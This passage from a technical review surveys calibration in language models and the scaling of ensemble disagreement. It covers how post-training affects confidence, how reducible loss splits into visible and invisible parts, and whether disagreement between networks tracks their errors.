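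Pretrained models can also be well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. They ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. When pretrained models answered directly, in a few words or a sentence, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Computing this confidence score requires sampling words, but only from a single set of weights.

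Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss through an easy adjustment to its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining makes any such adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token.

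Step-by-step reasoning violates this condition, because the model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Pretrained models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

If a model is calibrated in this sense, an answer that all 50 samples share should almost always be right, so many of the unanimous errors in the previous section probably come from lower sampling temperatures or later training.

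### What later training does to calibration

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer one of two answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on answers that a program can check. Only supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't predict calibration after the other two. They compared pretrained, supervised and DPO versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated.

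Other studies find that confident errors increase with each kind of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through all three stages. By one of its criteria, the rate of confident hallucinations reached 3.83% after reinforcement learning, 37% higher than after DPO and 13.7 times the rate of the pretrained model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning worsened overconfidence on mathematics, where the ECE of the models it tested already exceeded 30%.

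*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames poor calibration on benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) gives a more mechanical explanation. Before reinforcement learning, nearly all of a model's sampled reasoning already ends with high confidence in a decision, so rewards for correctness can only reinforce confident reasoning. In its experiments on Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data.

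Some of this damage can be reversed without sampling weights. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. One of these, supervised fine-tuning, restored good calibration. Another, DPO, lowered ECE because accuracy rose, but it also lowered AUROC to 0.785, which means the model's confidence became worse at identifying errors. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the pretrained model to recalibrate its post-trained version, and describes an earlier method that chooses a temperature to make the two models' probabilities match.

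Fine-tuning on a task can also improve how well confidence scores rank outputs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this with the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is no better than random rejection. On English–Afrikaans translation, supervised fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.09 to 0.37 for average token probability and from 0.01 to 0.30 for BLEUVar, which measures disagreement between dropout networks. On reading comprehension, the ratio rose from 0.06 to 0.35 for token probability and from −0.05 to 0.10 for BLEUVar. After fine-tuning, token probability therefore ranked outputs better than BLEUVar on both tasks, although it needs only one run. Neither score worked on grade-school mathematics.

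### Visible and invisible loss

A well-calibrated model can still know very little, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ask how much of a model's remaining error disagreement can reveal.

They start with the average log loss $L(q)$ of a model $q$. Part of it, $E$, is irreducible, because even the true next-token distribution can't predict the text with certainty. The rest is reducible, and for a calibrated model they identify it with model uncertainty. They then combine $S$ networks by averaging their log probabilities and renormalizing. If $\bar{L}$ is the networks' average loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of the combination, the reducible loss has two parts:

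$$\bar{L} - E = \underbrace{(\bar{L} - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part equals the average divergence of the networks from their combination, so a user can compute it without knowing the right answer. The invisible part is the combination's remaining error.

Suppose the next token is "yes" with true probability 0.9 and "no" otherwise. One network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. Their average loss is 0.527 and the irreducible loss is 0.325, which leaves 0.202 of reducible loss. The combined network gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 and has a loss of 0.475. The visible part of the reducible loss is therefore 0.053, and the invisible part is 0.150. If both networks had given "yes" a probability of 2/3, the visible part would be zero and the invisible part would still be 0.150.

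Real language models also have much more invisible loss than visible loss. The table shows three sizes from Delphi, a family with three separately trained networks at each size. Losses are in natural-log units (nats) per byte of web text collected in August 2026. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the measured visible loss by 1.5 to estimate the visible loss for an unlimited number of such networks. The irreducible loss is assumed to be 0.334, the lowest loss of any model they tested.

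| Parameters per network | Average loss | Loss of three combined | Visible (estimated) | Invisible (estimated) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.021 | 0.165 | 11.1% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14.4% |

At the largest size, combining three networks lowered the loss by 2.4%, while the best recalibration of a single network lowered it by about 0.13%. Most of the gain from combining networks therefore comes from better predictions rather than corrected confidence.

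### How the two parts change with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models with up to 671 billion parameters, and also trained a family of small models. Within each family, both parts of the loss roughly follow a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with the visible part falling as $cN^{-\gamma}$ and the invisible part as $AN^{-\alpha}$. A part with a larger exponent falls faster as $N$ grows.

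| Family | Sizes in the fit | Visible exponent $\gamma$ | Invisible exponent $\alpha$ | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
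| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Their own byte-level models | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

C4 and Dolma are collections of training text. The Qwen networks in each pair come from different generations, so they differ in more than their random seed. The Pythia fit is sensitive to the choice of model sizes, and including the two smallest lowers its visible exponent to 0.138.

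Disagreement has an exponent of 0.200, so it halves when the networks become 32 times larger. The invisible loss has an exponent of 0.326, so it halves when they become only about 8 times larger. Disagreement therefore shrinks but makes up a growing share of the error. It remains a minority share even when extrapolated to a trillion parameters, where the networks would still have 58% to 90% of their reducible loss in common.

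The claim that the share grows depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit a value of 0.317 nats per byte and consider values between 0.260 and 0.334. If the true value were zero, the trend would reverse in all the public families. The reversal happens at values between 0.14 and 0.20, well below the lowest loss any tested model has reached, but a future model with a loss below those values would refute the claim. The visible exponents don't depend on the assumed irreducible loss.

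The amount of training data had a surprisingly small effect on disagreement between random seeds. In the byte-level models, disagreement changed little after 25 bytes per parameter, although under the assumptions of Jain and Bates, disagreement due to limited data should halve when the data double. Disagreement apparently also reflects something else, such as the limits of the architecture or optimizer. It was larger and more persistent on tokens that are hard to predict.

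At equal total parameters and training data, most pairs and triples of combined networks still had a higher loss than one larger network. For Pythia, the fitted laws predict that a pair would start to beat a single network of twice the size only when each member reaches somewhere between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters. On specialized text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the networks disagree more, many combinations already beat the larger network.

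### Whether disagreement finds the errors

A large visible share is of little use unless the networks disagree at the positions where the loss is reducible. To test whether they do, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible loss at individual positions in a text by how far the networks' predictions were from those of a stronger model. For example, they used Qwen2.5-72B as the reference for the smaller Qwen models and a 25-billion-parameter Delphi model for the Delphi networks. They then compared how well the entropy of one network and the disagreement between two or three tracked the estimated loss, using rank correlation and a straight-line fit.

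The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that each score predicted on held-out positions, at the largest size tested in each family. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The last column shows results for a linear predictor trained on a network's internal activations.

| Family | Disagreement | Entropy of one network | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
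| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Disagreement was a better predictor than entropy in all four public families at these sizes. In the byte-level models, entropy was better at every size up to 51 million parameters. This difference is consistent with the growing share of the error that disagreement captures, which should make disagreement more informative.

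However, the test favours disagreement in two ways. First, the estimated loss at each position is the networks' average divergence from the reference model, which by definition includes their divergence from their own combination, so some of the correlation is built in. Second, in the Qwen result, the reference model belongs to the same generation as one network in each pair, so any difference between the generations raises both the disagreement and the apparent error of the other network.

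The reference can also share errors with the smaller models, and the test would miss those. The test covers next-token prediction on ordinary web text, with 1,280 positions from 40 documents for each public family. A score that predicts next-token loss need not identify wrong answers to questions. Even so, this is better evidence for disagreement than most of the error-detection studies provide, because entropy mixes model uncertainty with the unpredictability of the text, and the distinction between the two mattered here.

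### Networks that share part of their training

Training several large models from scratch costs too much for most users, so the practical question is how much disagreement survives when networks share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models, saved them at four points, and continued each with the remaining data in a different order. They compared the final networks with others that had used a different random seed from the start. If $b/T$ is the fraction of training that two networks share, the fraction of disagreement they lose is roughly

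$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Networks that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and networks that share 90% lose about 82%. The formula describes only the measured range, because it gives a loss of 86% for networks that share all of their training, when the loss must be 100%.

Adapters lost even more disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the model 62.5% of the way through training and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. These pairs kept only 9% to 18% of the disagreement between independent networks. Higher ranks improved the individual adapters, but even the highest rank kept less than half the disagreement of networks that had continued training all their weights. Two adapters combined also had a higher loss than one network that had continued training normally.

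Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that shared training limits both adapter ensembles and methods that approximate the posterior around a single solution. They reason that draws from a Gaussian centred on one set of trained weights in effect branch at the very end of training, so they all inherit what that run learned.

This is plausible for variational posteriors, but the study didn't measure any. How far two networks move apart as they continue training depends only on the data order, whereas the spread of a variational posterior depends on the fitted variances and any temperature the user applies. A wide enough posterior could produce as much disagreement as independent training, but the extra disagreement might not be useful. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded networks for disagreeing with the run they had branched from, disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the networks'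 average loss also rose, cancelling 93% to 106% of the benefit. Widening a posterior by hand might fail in the same way.

The adapter experiment also differs from normal use. Its adapters continued pretraining on the same kind of text, while most users train adapters on a new task with little data. Such adapters could still differ in their predictions on the new task. The models were small, with at most 170 million parameters, and each size had only one parent run.

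The translation experiments give the conclusion mixed support. Daheim and colleagues found that separately trained networks clearly outperformed draws from one posterior only when training started from scratch, and Malinin and Gales's checkpoint ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs nearly as well as independent networks. Losing most of the disagreement doesn't necessarily remove most of its value, because detection depends on where the networks disagree as well as how much.

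### Whether disagreement collapses in large models

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured a variational posterior at several model sizes, though only for image classifiers. In residual networks with 12 to 60 million parameters, trained using IVON, disagreement between draws increased with size. With Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement stayed roughly flat in the same architecture and fell with size in vision transformers. It also fell with size among the separately trained language models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. The direction of the trend therefore seems to depend on the method and the architecture, so we can't assume that an exponent from separately trained networks applies to a variational text generator.

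Rosso and colleagues' results on language are more limited. They applied a Laplace approximation to adapters on Phi-2, a pretrained language model, and found that uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that the huge amount of pretraining data had already saturated the uncertainty. If so, this posterior would fail the check that its spread should narrow with more data, at least over the range they tested. When they trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on modular arithmetic, uncertainty from dropout did fall as the data grew, but the pattern became clear only after very long training. They also report that the exponents vary unpredictably with design choices.

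Kirsch (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement can collapse in large models because a wide network already behaves like an ensemble. If one divides many networks into groups and averages the predictions within each group, the averages disagree less as the groups get bigger. The networks within each group still disagree, but the averages don't show it. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over its internal components in a similar way.

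In his experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten different subnetworks from a single wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove his explanation, and he didn't test language models.

The collapse had mixed effects on detection. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into larger and larger groups, disagreement between the groups became somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images. But in the digit experiment, detection improved slightly as the networks grew and disagreed less.

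Disagreement between Delphi networks fell by about half while their size increased 22-fold, and their shared error fell by about two thirds. "Collapse" is therefore too strong a word for the decline in disagreement measured so far in language models. Kirsch's concern still applies to a user who treats the value of disagreement as the amount the model doesn't know, since at every size in the table above, most of the reducible loss did not show up in the disagreement.
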